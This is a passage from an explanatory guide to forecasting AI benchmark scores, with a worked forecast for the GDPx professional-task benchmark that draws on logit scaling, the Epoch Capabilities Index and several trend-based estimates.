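1. Identify the kind of refresh. After a fresh sample from the old recipe, a fall may well be inflation. After a change of activity, the old and new scores are barely related.
2. Check the harness and the scoring rule. Look for limits on turns or spending, lost memory, all-or-nothing grading and penalties for slow play, and find out which published score will settle the forecast.
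3. Look for a middling test, where the same models score somewhere between 20% and 80%. If they hold steady there, the models haven't got worse.
4. Put both versions on one scale. Convert the scores to logits or use the Epoch Capabilities Index, and treat the gap as difficulty unless there is separate evidence of inflation.
5. Write down a range and a date before the next model comes out. Estimate the pace in more than one way, because two early scores can give almost any answer.

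### A forecast for GDPx

GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, was launched by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 1 November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best launch score, 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had 16.4%.

GDPx is a separate test, not a new version of an older one. Its makers object to how GDPval chose its fields, and they picked fields where they expect frontier models to matter most. Because the two tests cover different kinds of work, high scores on GDPval and 12% on GDPx are no evidence that the GDPval scores were inflated.

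Two features of the scoring lower the results. In law and finance, a task counts only if the model gets it completely right. In cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI do what people intend), safety filters sometimes stop models from attempting a task. Kan and colleagues also publish a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. A forecast has to name the ranking it uses, and this one uses the main ranking.

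OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a desktop computer, can serve as a middling test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6%, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out about eight weeks earlier. The gain is 0.32 logits, or about 0.17 a month, so the models were clearly still improving before GDPx arrived.

Epoch AI's index combines 41 benchmarks into a common scale. Opus 5.5 scored 169 on it, and the newer Fable 5.2 and Astra score about 173. Those four points correspond to a rise on GDPx of 0.36 logits for Fable 5.2 and 0.56 for Astra. If the index keeps rising at its recent pace of 14 points a year, the GDPx record would rise by another 0.6 to 1 logit by the end of May 2027.

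| Assumed pace | Forecast for the end of May 2027 |
|---|---|
| Index trend, with Fable 5.2's gain per index point | 31% |
| Index trend, with Astra's gain per index point | 39% |
| OSWorld 2.0, July to September 2026 | 41% |
| Remote Labor Index, October 2025 to July 2026 | 52% |
| SWE-bench Pro, September 2025 to mid-2026 | 64% |
| GDPx's own first 25 days | 94% |

The last row isn't credible because it treats a month with two big model releases as the normal pace, and because, with 206 tasks, the difference between 12% and 19.3% is only about twice its standard error. If SemiAnalysis chose tasks partly because Opus 5.5 failed them, some of the early rise would also be regression to the mean. The safety filters could slow the later rise. If they blocked every task in three of the 11 fields and the fields were equally large, the ceiling would be 73%, and the forecast in the Remote Labor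 Index row would fall from 52% to 46%.

A reasonable forecast for the best score on the main ranking at the end of May 2027 is 45%, with an 80% chance that it lies between 25% and 65%. The 45% is slightly higher than the index implies because forecasters have more often been too low than too high.

The other two targets need separate estimates. The tasks are only a month old, so Astra, which currently scores 19.3%, might score 16% to 19% on a matched fresh test. For unsupervised professional work in the same fields, a range of about 10% to 19% is sensible. METR's discount would give about 11% if applied proportionally and 8% if applied in logits, but METR measured code that had passed automated tests, and all-or-nothing grading of a whole task is probably stricter than those tests. None of these figures applies to the wider economy, because GDPx excludes fields such as government and real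 estate by design.
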